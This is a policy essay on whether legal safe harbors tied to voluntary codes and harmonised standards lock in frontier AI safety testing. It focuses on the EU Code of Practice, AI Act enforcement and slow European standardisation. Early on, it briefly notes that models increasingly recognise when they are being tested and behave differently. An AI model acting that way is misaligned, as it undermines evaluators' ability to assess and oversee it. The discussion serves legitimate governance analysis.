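# Safe harbors from voluntary codes, and whether they freeze frontier AI safety practice

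## What does it mean for a safe harbor to freeze safety practice?

A safe harbor is a legal rule that reduces or removes the legal exposure of anyone who follows a named code, standard or framework, perhaps through a smaller fine or a defence in court. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have begun to write such rules for artificial intelligence, including for the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The worry is lock-in, meaning that companies may keep doing only what the text described when it was finished, even as the models change and better ways of testing them appear.

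### Why lawmakers leave the detail to codes and standards

Frontier developers run evaluations to test what their models can do, tend to do, or might do if misused. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people or automated systems attack the model and change their approach as they find weak points. Developers also try to make their models safer through mitigations, such as limits on who can use a model, filters on its inputs and outputs, and protection of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

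Many leading developers also publish a framework, a document that connects the tests to the mitigations. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with one in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Frameworks are usually built from if-then commitments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example: if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

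Tests of this kind become less useful over time, because a benchmark no longer distinguishes between models once most of them score near the top, and because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. One of their examples is the amount of computing power that went into training a model, which some rules use to decide who has to manage risk. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by using more computing power while it works on an answer, which a training threshold does not count.

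Legislatures tend to put the goal in the statute and leave the method to a document that is easier to change. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act does not make clear what this means in practice. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 (the EU code) sets out the steps for these providers.

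Lawmakers also lacked the expertise. According to the newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, companies had the deepest technical understanding of their own systems, and early laws drew on it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford adds that a voluntary trial shows whether a practice works before it becomes compulsory, which is roughly how aviation safety rules developed. But that took decades in aviation, and Wildeford doubts there will be as much time with AI.

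### Codes, standards and safe harbors

Here, a code is a set of commitments that companies choose to sign or follow. A standard is more formal. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-119 Revised* (2017), written for federal agencies, defines standards as rules, conditions, guidelines or characteristics for products and processes, for common and repeated use. This definition includes test methods but excludes institutional codes of ethics. A harmonised standard is written by a European standards body at the European Commission's request, and it takes legal effect when the EU cites it in its Official Journal. Companies may ignore any of these documents unless a law requires them to comply, but a safe harbor gives them a reason to comply anyway.

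*Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors* (Davies, 2020) quotes *Black's Law Dictionary*, which defines a safe harbor as a provision that "affords protection from liability or penalty". The metaphor dates from the 1950s. Congress has seldom used the term in a statute, and judges and agencies usually apply it later, so readers have to identify a safe harbor by its effect rather than its name.

Staying outside a safe harbor is not in itself unlawful. Law professor Susan Morse's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (University of Texas School of Law, 2025) illustrates this with E-Verify, a federal service for checking whether someone may work in the United States. An employer who uses it faces no penalty if the new worker later turns out to be ineligible. But a worker can also prove eligibility in other ways, such as with a green card.

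*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "safe harbor" more narrowly, to mean reduced penalties or immunity for companies that find their own violations through audits, disclose them promptly and fix them. This definition excludes most of the rewards that lawmakers attach to codes and standards, which range from a slight advantage in court to complete protection.

### Six rewards, from weakest to strongest

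Suppose criminals use a model from an invented developer, Tarnbrook, to write malicious software that shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital can sue Tarnbrook, and a regulator can seek a fine, on the claim that Tarnbrook did not take reasonable care to test the model's hacking ability before release. Tarnbrook replies that it followed a recognised code.

| Reward | What happens to the claim |
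|---|---|
| Evidence of good conduct | The court weighs Tarnbrook's compliance with the code alongside everything else, and may still find it careless. |
| Mitigation of fines | The regulator proves the claim and fines Tarnbrook, but by less. |
| Lighter supervision | The regulator checks Tarnbrook less often and may never discover the gap in its testing. The hospital can still sue. |
| Affirmative defence | Tarnbrook has to raise the code itself and prove that it followed it. If it succeeds, the claim fails, even if the hospital has proved everything else. |
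| Rebuttable presumption | Once Tarnbrook shows that it followed the code, the court takes it to have met its legal duty. The hospital then has to prove that it did not. |
| Full immunity | The court dismisses the claim, however poor the testing was. |

Compliance with a voluntary code can count as evidence of good conduct without a new statute. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* explains that courts already look to industry standards when they decide what reasonable care requires, and an article in Lawfare describes failure to follow them as strong evidence of negligence. Compliance helps a defendant less than non-compliance hurts. Fryc cites a 1994 case, *General Motors v. Moseley*, as an exception to the courts' usual leniency over punitive damages, the extra sums that punish bad conduct. The manufacturer had met industry standards but had resisted safer designs for economic reasons.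 So where compliance is only evidence, a developer that knows of a better test and ignores it still takes a legal risk.

Besides reducing fines, a safe harbor can limit damages in private lawsuits. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026), a law firm's survey of state cybersecurity statutes, describes a Connecticut law that shields a business with a qualifying security programme from punitive damages after a data breach, unless the business was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. The victims can still recover their losses.

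Lighter supervision can have a large effect on behaviour even though it changes nobody's legal duty. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that they would not raise an audit flag if special education students made up no more than 8.5% of enrolment. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. Morse attributes the fall to administrators' wish to avoid an audit, which is easy to believe given how close the final share was to 8.5%. The table orders rewards by how much legal exposure they remove, which may be quite different from how much they affect behaviour.

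Texas is a clear example of a state with an affirmative defence in its AI law. Fryc describes a statute that protects developers who comply with the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, or with another recognised framework. An affirmative defence does not stop anyone from suing. The cybersecurity statutes that Crowell & Moring survey also leave companies exposed to other kinds of legal action, such as contract claims.

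In EU law this presumption is called the presumption of conformity, and it attaches to harmonised standards. It shifts the burden of proof but leaves the duty in place, as *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains. Signing the EU code brings something weaker. Companies may legally comply without following the standards, but the alternatives can be "more costly and time-consuming", according to a study of EU product rules quoted in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025).

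Immunity for AI developers exists mainly in proposals, which limit it to certain claims. Under Ball's (2025) proposal, developers could opt in to certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. In exchange, they would be protected from tort liability (civil liability for harm) when customers misuse their models. Tarnbrook would probably qualify, since the harm came from criminals who used its product. A hospital harmed by a model acting on its own might still have a claim.

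The table's order is not strict, because an affirmative defence can protect a company more than a presumption does, depending on the wording. Suppose that a much better hacking test was available when Tarnbrook released its model. Under a presumption, the hospital can argue that reasonable care required the better test. If an affirmative defence depends only on whether Tarnbrook followed the code, the better test is irrelevant. For lock-in, the label matters less than whether a company that ignores a better method still risks liability.

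### How the wording ages

The wording of the protected text matters as much as the size of the reward. Drafters can specify a method ("run test X"), a result ("keep risk acceptable") or a moving benchmark ("follow the state of the art").

A named method is easy to follow and check, but it goes out of date fastest. METR found that the xAI and Magic frameworks rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other companies' frameworks. A score on a public benchmark is clear to everyone, but it stops being informative once models saturate the benchmark.

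OpenAI's framework comes closer to specifying a result, since it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a highly capable model. OMB calls this type of standard a performance standard, meaning one that sets required results and criteria for verifying them but leaves the method open. The required result hardly goes out of date, but the criteria can. An auditor needs some test to decide whether risk is acceptable, and if all auditors use the same test, their practice fixes the method that the standard left open.

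The difficulty with a moving benchmark is vagueness. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, says that either somebody revises a standard's specific requirements as fast as the technology changes, or the standard stays abstract and gives users and auditors little guidance. Somebody also has to decide what the state of the art is. If that just means whatever leading companies do, the benchmark moves only after one of them changes its practice.

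A statute can partly avoid this by referring to the latest edition of a detailed document. Nevada shields businesses that accept payment cards from damages for data breaches if they complied with the "current version" of the card industry's security standard and were not grossly negligent. The standard is specific, and the legal requirement changes whenever the industry updates it. How current the protection is depends on how often the industry makes those updates.

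Courts can also change how a fixed text applies, but slowly. In 1959 Congress exempted the garment industry from a ban on certain union boycotts. Davies traces how judges narrowed that exemption over the following decades. A reported decision first held in 2003 that the exemption did not excuse unions from their separate duty to represent members fairly.

### A version of the claim that evidence could refute

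Weil and Arnold (2025), in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, stated the worry directly. They argued that safe harbors for fairly light measures, such as transparency and outside verification, would greatly weaken companies' incentive to reduce risk in ways that the law does not expressly require. The final version of that report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), contains a more general warning that early policy choices can create "enduring path dependencies". Both are predictions. To check them against what developers do, one needs a narrower claim:

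*Developers' practice stays at the level of the year in which the text was written, because of the legal reward, although better methods exist.*

Suppose the code that Tarnbrook follows names a benchmark of hacking questions. Two years later, every new model scores near the top, and researchers have published a better test in which the model attacks a realistic copy of a company network. Tarnbrook still uses only the questions, but the cause is uncertain. The new test may be too expensive, or Tarnbrook may see no reason to pay for it when its competitors don't.

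The reward becomes a plausible cause of a freeze if developers outside the safe harbor adopt the network trial and those inside it do not, or if Tarnbrook keeps improving its tests for risks the code does not cover while its hacking tests stay the same. If protected developers adopt the new trial as quickly as anyone else, the claim that the safe harbor freezes practice is false for that method, even if the code looks dated. These comparisons are imperfect evidence because developers choose whether to join. More careful developers may be likelier to sign up, and their good habits could then hide a real slowdown caused by the reward.

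What would have happened without the reward also matters. Wildeford recalls that Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and later withdrew the promise. If competition would have pushed testing below the code's original standard, a code that keeps testing at that standard has done some good, even if a better-designed one would have done more.

Lock-in is easy to confuse with a code that was too weak from the start. The way to tell is to compare the text with the best practice on the day of its adoption. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, collects complaints of this kind about the first company frameworks: their danger thresholds were loose enough for reasonable people to read them differently, and they had no clear mechanism for regular updates. A law that rewarded companies for meeting those documents would have started out behind.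 (By December 2025 METR found provisions for updates in all twelve frameworks.)

Poor enforcement is also different from lock-in, because it lets companies do less than the code requires. Under lock-in, companies comply fully, and the problem is that their practice stays fixed at what the code requires. Outsiders cannot always tell which is happening. Bengio and colleagues report that external checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks remain limited, and they cite a study that found uneven fulfilment of earlier voluntary commitments.

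The remedies also differ. Redrafting helps with a weak code, and inspections help with one that companies ignore. Neither is enough to fix lock-in, because a new draft will also become outdated and stricter enforcement would hold Tarnbrook more firmly to its outdated questions.

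## What does a company gain by signing the EU code of practice?

The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers (companies that put such models on the EU market). Its Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

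Signing the Safety and Security chapter takes little more than a form, but a company that signs agrees to adopt a framework, test its models, protect their weights and report serious incidents. Before it puts a model on the market, it also sends a Model Report describing the model's risks, tests and mitigations to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

### The legal effect of signing

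The AI Act deals with codes of practice mainly in Articles 53, 55, 56 and 101. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a marked-up copy of the Act that includes the changes the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, made in July 2026.

Article 53 lists the duties of all providers, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, including evaluation, risk mitigation and cybersecurity. The Omnibus changed neither article. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) cover how a provider can show that it has met these duties, and they offer the same options:

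- It can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published.
- It can comply with a harmonised standard, which brings a presumption of conformity for the duties that the standard covers.
- It can show that it complies by other adequate means, which the Commission then assesses.

A code therefore brings no presumption of conformity. The Commission presents the EU code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but only the standards can provide that presumption, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

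Suppose the AI Office doubts that Tarnbrook, the invented developer whose model was used by criminals against a hospital, tested its model's hacking ability well enough. If Tarnbrook had met a harmonised standard for such tests, the AI Office would have to treat its testing duty as met unless the Office could show otherwise. As a signatory, Tarnbrook can point to the code and to its Model Report. The AI Office will take both seriously, but it does not have to presume that they are enough.

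The drafters wrote this limit into the code. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial web edition, reproduces the objectives, which state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The copyright chapter has a similar warning about copyright law, which remains a matter for the courts, so a signatory that follows the chapter perfectly can still lose a copyright case.

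Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite all providers to join a code, and those whose models pose no systemic risk can limit themselves to the Article 53 duties. If the AI Office finds the code inadequate, the Commission may instead impose common rules that bind every provider, so signatories share an interest in the code's reputation.

The Omnibus did change this article. Under the earlier wording of paragraph 6, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, assessed codes together. The Commission could also approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal measure, and give it "general validity" across the EU. Under the new wording, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission assesses codes itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and can no longer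 give them general validity. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, but in practice the Commission lets providers rely on a code that it has found adequate.

Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). When the Commission sets the amount, it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made in a code. The article does not specify a discount for these commitments or guarantee that they will count in the provider's favour. A company that signed and then ignored its commitments might look worse than one that never signed.

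### The adequacy opinion

Providers could rely on the code only after officials had assessed its text. On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission published an opinion that the code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55. The AI Board reached the same conclusion.

The opinion assesses the code itself and does not certify any company. According to the CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission found that the code had clear objectives and practical tools, including a standard form for documenting models. It acknowledged that the code had no formal performance indicators but considered the reporting commitments adequate for now. It can reassess the code later.

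The code lacks indicators, such as numerical targets, that a signatory could use to prove it had kept its promise. Somebody at the AI Office therefore has to read the company's documents and judge whether, for example, its evaluations were good enough. Signing gives a company an agreed list of topics and procedures, but leaves much of the judgement about quality to the regulator.

### What the Commission offers signatories

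Most of the practical gains come from the European Commission's guidance. In July 2025, its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) offered signatories "streamlined compliance". The Commission's questions and answers on signing explain how it treats signatories differently from other providers.

| | Signatories | Other providers |
|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | They can rely on the code. | They have to report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the code. |
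| Focus of enforcement | The Commission concentrates on whether they adhere to the code. | The AI Office has to work out from their explanations whether their measures are adequate. |
| Trust | They benefit from "increased trust" because they are open about what they do. | The AI Office expects to understand their compliance less well. |
| Requests for information and model access | The Commission gives no number or limit. | They may receive more, throughout a model's life. |
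| Gaps soon after signing | The AI Office assumes good faith and helps them catch up. | The guidance makes no similar offer. |

The good-faith promise was mainly useful at the start. The Commission justified it on the grounds that the code had only recently been published, and gave the example of cybersecurity measures that take time to install. A company that signs in late 2026 has a weaker case for the same patience, since the code will have been public for more than a year.

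Signatories are supervised more lightly, but they don't necessarily disclose less. They hand over their framework and Model Reports without waiting for a request, and the Commission gives this as its reason for trusting them. A company that hasn't signed might avoid some of this paperwork at first, then have to answer detailed questions, including about later changes to its models. Part of what a signatory saves is the work of inventing and defending its own format.

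Signatories also get to discuss the code with the AI Office, which chairs a Signatory Taskforce they set up to help the code apply consistently. A company unsure how to interpret a commitment could gain more from regular contact with the people who will enforce it than from a small reduction in a possible fine.

These benefits are less secure than a statutory right. The Commission can change its enforcement priorities without amending the AI Act, and guidance on what it will examine first does not prevent it from examining other issues. Signatories can also withdraw at any time, after which they have to show compliance like any other provider.

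### Who signed and who refused

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the official list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. The list does not explain the lower number. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, and smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. Many of the smaller ones are unlikely to have a model with systemic risk, so the total is a poor guide to how many companies the Safety and Security chapter affects.

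xAI signed only that chapter. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. The choice has a price, because a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the code's help with the corresponding duties. xAI has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. For safety it is in the same position as OpenAI or Google.

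Meta refused to sign any part of the code, though the AI Act still applies to it. The company argued that the code would hold back innovation and accused Europe of "heading down the wrong path". Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, added that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty contradicts the Commission's claim that signatories get more legal certainty, but both have a point. The code specifies which documents to produce and which steps to take, while the Act alone is much vaguer. But signatories also promise a "state-of-the-art" framework and "acceptable" risk, and a company may reasonably fear that a regulator will read those words more strictly than it does. A company that doesn't sign avoids those promises but still faces uncertainty, because it has to persuade the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

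The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba also haven't signed, but most of the leading Western developers have signed the safety chapter. This makes lock-in harder to study, because Meta is almost the only large American non-signatory to compare them with. If Meta's testing differed from Google's, the code could be the reason, but so could any other difference between the two companies.

### How supervision began

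Providers had duties under the Act for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists its powers to request information, demand access to a model for evaluation, require mitigations, impose fines, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It also explains that the AI Office had been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025 and would still try these first, using formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

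The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, had found the AI Office very cooperative until then, but reads the requests as a sign that it now expects providers to have signed the code or to be complying with the code's three chapters in another way.

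More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests from the EU, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission did not name them. Such requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

The AI Office sent too many requests for all of them to have gone to signatories. The official list had 22 names at about that time, including xAI, so at least nine recipients must have been outside the code. This does not show that outsiders were more likely to receive a request, which would depend on how many providers are outside the code and how many of the 22 signatories got a letter.

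Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the safety questions did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. In both cases the AI Office seems to have asked the companies it knew too little about.

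This fits the Commission's promise to signatories, since companies that send in frameworks and Model Reports leave it with less to ask about. It fits equally well with a rule that doesn't depend on whether a company signed. Under such a rule, a company that hadn't signed but answered every informal question might have avoided a formal one, and a signatory that had published no training-data summary could have received one.

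Signing does not protect a company from formal questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, had received requests from the Commission about that summer's hacking incidents. Neither company could expect the Commission to accept its signature as an answer to a specific safety concern. Comparing a signatory with a non-signatory that had similar incidents would be more useful, but the Commission has not published enough about its requests for that comparison.

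### How strong is the reward?

The reward for signing the EU code is near the bottom of the scale that runs from evidence of good conduct to full immunity. The main benefit is lighter, or at least more predictable, supervision. Adherence also serves as evidence of compliance, and commitments may reduce a fine. The code offers less than an affirmative defence, because the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the Act even if the signatory proved it had kept every commitment.

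The Act also does not protect signatories from private lawsuits. The hospital that sued Tarnbrook could pursue its case whether or not the company had signed, and following the code would at most be evidence of reasonable care.

Even a weak legal reward can change behaviour, as it did when Texas school districts cut special education enrolment to avoid an audit flag. For a frontier developer, a long dispute with the regulator over whether its methods are adequate could delay a release, and the Commission can ultimately take a model off the market. Avoiding these outcomes may matter more to developers than a smaller fine. But companies' choices suggest that the reward is not overwhelming. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI rejected two of its three chapters because it objected to their content.

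The legal position is fairly reassuring about lock-in, because the Commission can look beyond the code to the duty in Article 55. A signatory that knows of a better hacking test and ignores it therefore cannot be sure that the code will protect it. The enforcement policy is less reassuring, because a company has good reason to spend its effort on what the code requires if officials mostly check adherence. Whether that holds back its testing depends on how demanding the commitments are.

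The same pressure reaches companies that did not sign. A provider that prepares a gap analysis has to compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the differences. Meta, for example, can choose another method, but the easiest one to defend will often be one the AI Office already knows from the code. If the code becomes outdated, it could therefore slow progress at non-signatories too, and comparing them with signatories would then understate its effect.

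## What protection would a harmonised European standard give, and how is one changed?

A harmonised standard would give companies the presumption of conformity that the EU code lacks. None exists yet for general-purpose models, but the EU has used harmonised standards for toys, radios, medical devices and building materials for decades, so there is a record of how they are developed and how well they stay up to date.

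### From request to presumption

The AI Act takes its system of standards from EU product safety law, as *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* explains. The procedure comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012):

1. The Commission asks one or more European standards organisations to write a standard, and sets the required content and a deadline. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC.
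2. The organisation has one month to say whether it accepts.
3. Experts draft the text by consensus. Only representatives of the national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, can decide to adopt it.
4. The Commission and the organisation assess whether the text meets the request.
5. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

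CEN and CENELEC draft their AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers but do not write the text, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. The Commission relies on outside consultants to assess harmonised standards. The consumer organisation ANEC wants to replace these consultants with a permanent team inside the Commission (CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*).

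The presumption of conformity begins when a standard is cited. *Article 40*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the amended provision, extends it to general-purpose models and to high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for uses such as filtering job applicants. It applies only "to the extent that those standards cover" the legal duties, so a standard on evaluation would not give a company that presumption for cybersecurity. Each cited AI standard will have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, which should make gaps fairly easy to find.

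If Tarnbrook had followed a cited standard for hacking tests, the AI Office could try to overcome the presumption by looking for a step that Tarnbrook had skipped, or by arguing that the standard itself was not good enough.

The Court of Justice of the EU described a challenger's task in much the same way in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P). It said that anyone who wants to challenge the presumption has to show that the product does not meet the standard or that the standard is deficient. An outdated standard can therefore be challenged, but the burden of proof is on the challenger. Two non-profit groups had brought the case after the Commission refused, on copyright grounds, to give them copies of four standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. In March 2024 the Court ruled for the groups, reasoning that cited standards are part of EU law and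 that people have an overriding interest in being able to read them.

The Court first treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law in 2016, in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14). A builder sued a supplier over stone fill that swelled and damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The Court held that it could interpret the European standard for the stone, because the standard determines whether a product gets the presumption. But it held that the presumption did not bind the Irish court when deciding under ordinary sales law whether the stone was fit for use.

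That second point matters to the hospital that sued Tarnbrook. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI, complying with a standard would protect Tarnbrook much better from the AI Office than from a private lawsuit, where compliance would only be evidence of reasonable care. But the case was about a sales contract and an older directive on construction products, so it is not certain that the same reasoning would apply to a negligence claim over an AI model.

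### Three and a half years for one AI standard

The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament. In October 2026 they published a standard on quality management for AI providers, 41 months after the request and 18 months after the original deadline. The other standards were still in development.

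Publication by CEN and CENELEC does not create the presumption either. The Commission planned to begin its substantive review only after they had published the first standards, and it cites a standard only if it passes that review.

Some of the delay came from the Commission's request for a new standard. It had found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for managing AI, did not match the quality management system that the Act requires. The organisations also had trouble with their own procedures. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes heated arguments among the hundreds of experts over working methods, participation rules and governance, and sees in them a real conflict between speed and technical quality.

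The Digital Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late standards as one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk rules. These will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The standards are optional, but lawmakers decided that starting on time without them would raise costs too much, so in practice the rules depended on the standards being finished.

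### Why there is no standard for general-purpose models

The 2023 request does not cover general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not made a separate request for them. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission chose to wait because it wants to test the code of practice first.

Article 40 requires the Commission to issue its requests "without undue delay". For general-purpose models it adds the words "as applicable", which may give the Commission some discretion over whether and when to ask. There is also a practical reason to wait, because a committee that began now would be trying to agree on evaluation methods that researchers are still replacing.

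If a standard arrives, it will probably replace the code as companies' main way to show compliance, since the Act lets providers rely on a code only until then. A signatory could keep following the code and present it as another adequate means of compliance, but this would protect it less than following the standard. A standard limited to evaluation would not replace the code's other parts so easily, because the presumption of conformity would not cover them.

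This is unlikely to happen soon. If the Commission made a request in December 2026 and CEN and CENELEC took as long as they did with the quality management standard, the first standard would appear around May 2030. They may be quicker this time because the committee already exists, but they would have to standardise tests for dangerous capabilities, and the field has much less experience with those than with quality management.

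### Common specifications as the fallback

The Commission can write technical rules itself if the standards organisations fail to deliver. The European Commission's *Article 41* page sets out when it may adopt these rules, called common specifications. It must first have asked for a harmonised standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

- no organisation accepted the request;
- the standards did not arrive by the deadline;
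- they did not do enough to address concerns about fundamental rights;
- they did not comply with the request.

In addition, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a suitable standard, and the Commission must not expect to publish such a reference within a reasonable period. A missed deadline alone does not meet these conditions. CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines for high-risk systems, but they can argue that the standards will be ready soon as long as drafts are progressing.

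The Commission cannot yet use this power for general-purpose models because it has not made the request that must come first. If the EU code failed now, the Commission could impose common rules only through its separate power under Article 56.

Common specifications bring the same presumption as harmonised standards, but a provider that does not follow them has the extra burden of justifying its alternative and showing that it is at least equivalent. Suppose a common specification named Tarnbrook's old benchmark of hacking questions. Tarnbrook could switch to the newer trial on a copy of a company network, but it would have to explain why the trial was at least as good. That should not be difficult if the trial really was better, but Tarnbrook would still have to write the explanation and the Commission would have to read it.

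The Commission can correct a common specification, which it writes itself, more directly than a harmonised standard. If a member state complains that a specification falls short of the Act, the Commission assesses the complaint and can amend the specification. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the corresponding parts of the specification. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, warns that extending the use of common specifications to more EU laws before the planned reform of standardisation could cause fragmentation and uncertainty.

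### What happens when a cited standard gets old

EU lawmakers expected standards bodies to update their AI standards as the state of the art changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. But the Official Journal cites a specific edition by year. A newer edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it there too, even if CEN and CENELEC have withdrawn the old one from their catalogue.

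Suppose a cited standard requires the hacking questions, and CEN and CENELEC publish a new edition that replaces them with the network trial. Until the Commission cites the new edition, Tarnbrook gets the presumption only if it uses the questions. When the Commission cites the new edition, it usually keeps the old reference valid for a transition period, often a year or more. Tarnbrook can keep the presumption with either method until the old reference lapses, and after that it needs the trial.

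Tarnbrook can use both methods throughout, and the only drawback is the expense. The legal risk comes from dropping the old method, so a dated standard is a bigger obstacle when a new test replaces an old one than when companies can add the new test alongside the old one.

The Commission cannot rewrite the standard to speed this up. Since a 2022 amendment to the European Union's standardisation regulation, only the national standards bodies can decide to adopt, revise or withdraw a standard the Commission has requested. The Commission can ask for a revision, but those bodies also decide whether to accept the request.

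Once a harmonised standard exists, national standards bodies may not publish a new or revised standard in the same field unless it is completely in line with the European one. If the German body, DIN, developed a better but incompatible hacking test, it could propose the test for the next European edition but could not publish it as a German standard in the meantime. Companies and research institutes can still publish and use whatever tests they like.

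#### Medical devices: an old edition in the Official Journal

ISO 14971 describes how medical device manufacturers should manage risk. A new edition appeared in December 2019, but the EU's list for its older directive on medical devices still cited the 2012 European edition. The requirements in that edition came unchanged from ISO's 2007 text, and only the European foreword and annexes were new.

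When the newer Medical Devices Regulation began to apply in May 2021, the Commission had not yet cited any edition of ISO 14971 under it. The Commission cited the 2019 edition, with a European amendment, in May 2022, about two and a half years after ISO published that edition. By then, parts of the text that had carried a presumption of conformity under the old directive were almost fifteen years old.

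The delay weakened the legal reward for updating, but the harm is easy to overstate. The 2019 edition kept most of the existing process, with more emphasis on the security of data and systems. EU law also required device makers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so they still had reason to update. A manufacturer that stayed with the 2012 edition could cite the Official Journal, but an assessor could still ask why it had ignored the current one.

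A two-and-a-half-year lag would matter more for a hacking benchmark than for a general description of risk management, because models can saturate a benchmark in that time.

#### Radio equipment: a standard with parts switched off

The Commission can also cite a standard while denying the presumption to some of its contents. It did this in January 2025 with EN 18031, a three-part standard on the cybersecurity of internet-connected radio equipment such as phones, smart toys and payment devices. The Commission had requested the standard in August 2022, and CEN and CENELEC published it two years later. The legal requirements were due to apply from 1 August 2025, so the Commission had little time to send the text back.

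The Commission found several weaknesses in the standard and restricted the presumption to address them. It denied the presumption to products that let users choose not to set a password, which the standard allowed. It also withheld the presumption from toys and childcare equipment where parents or guardians could not control access. For equipment that handles money, it decided that the standard's criteria for secure updates were not sufficient.

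Manufacturers that fully applied the cited standard could assess their own products. But if a product fell under one of these restrictions, its manufacturer generally had to pay an independent body to examine it, even when the product fully complied with EN 18031.

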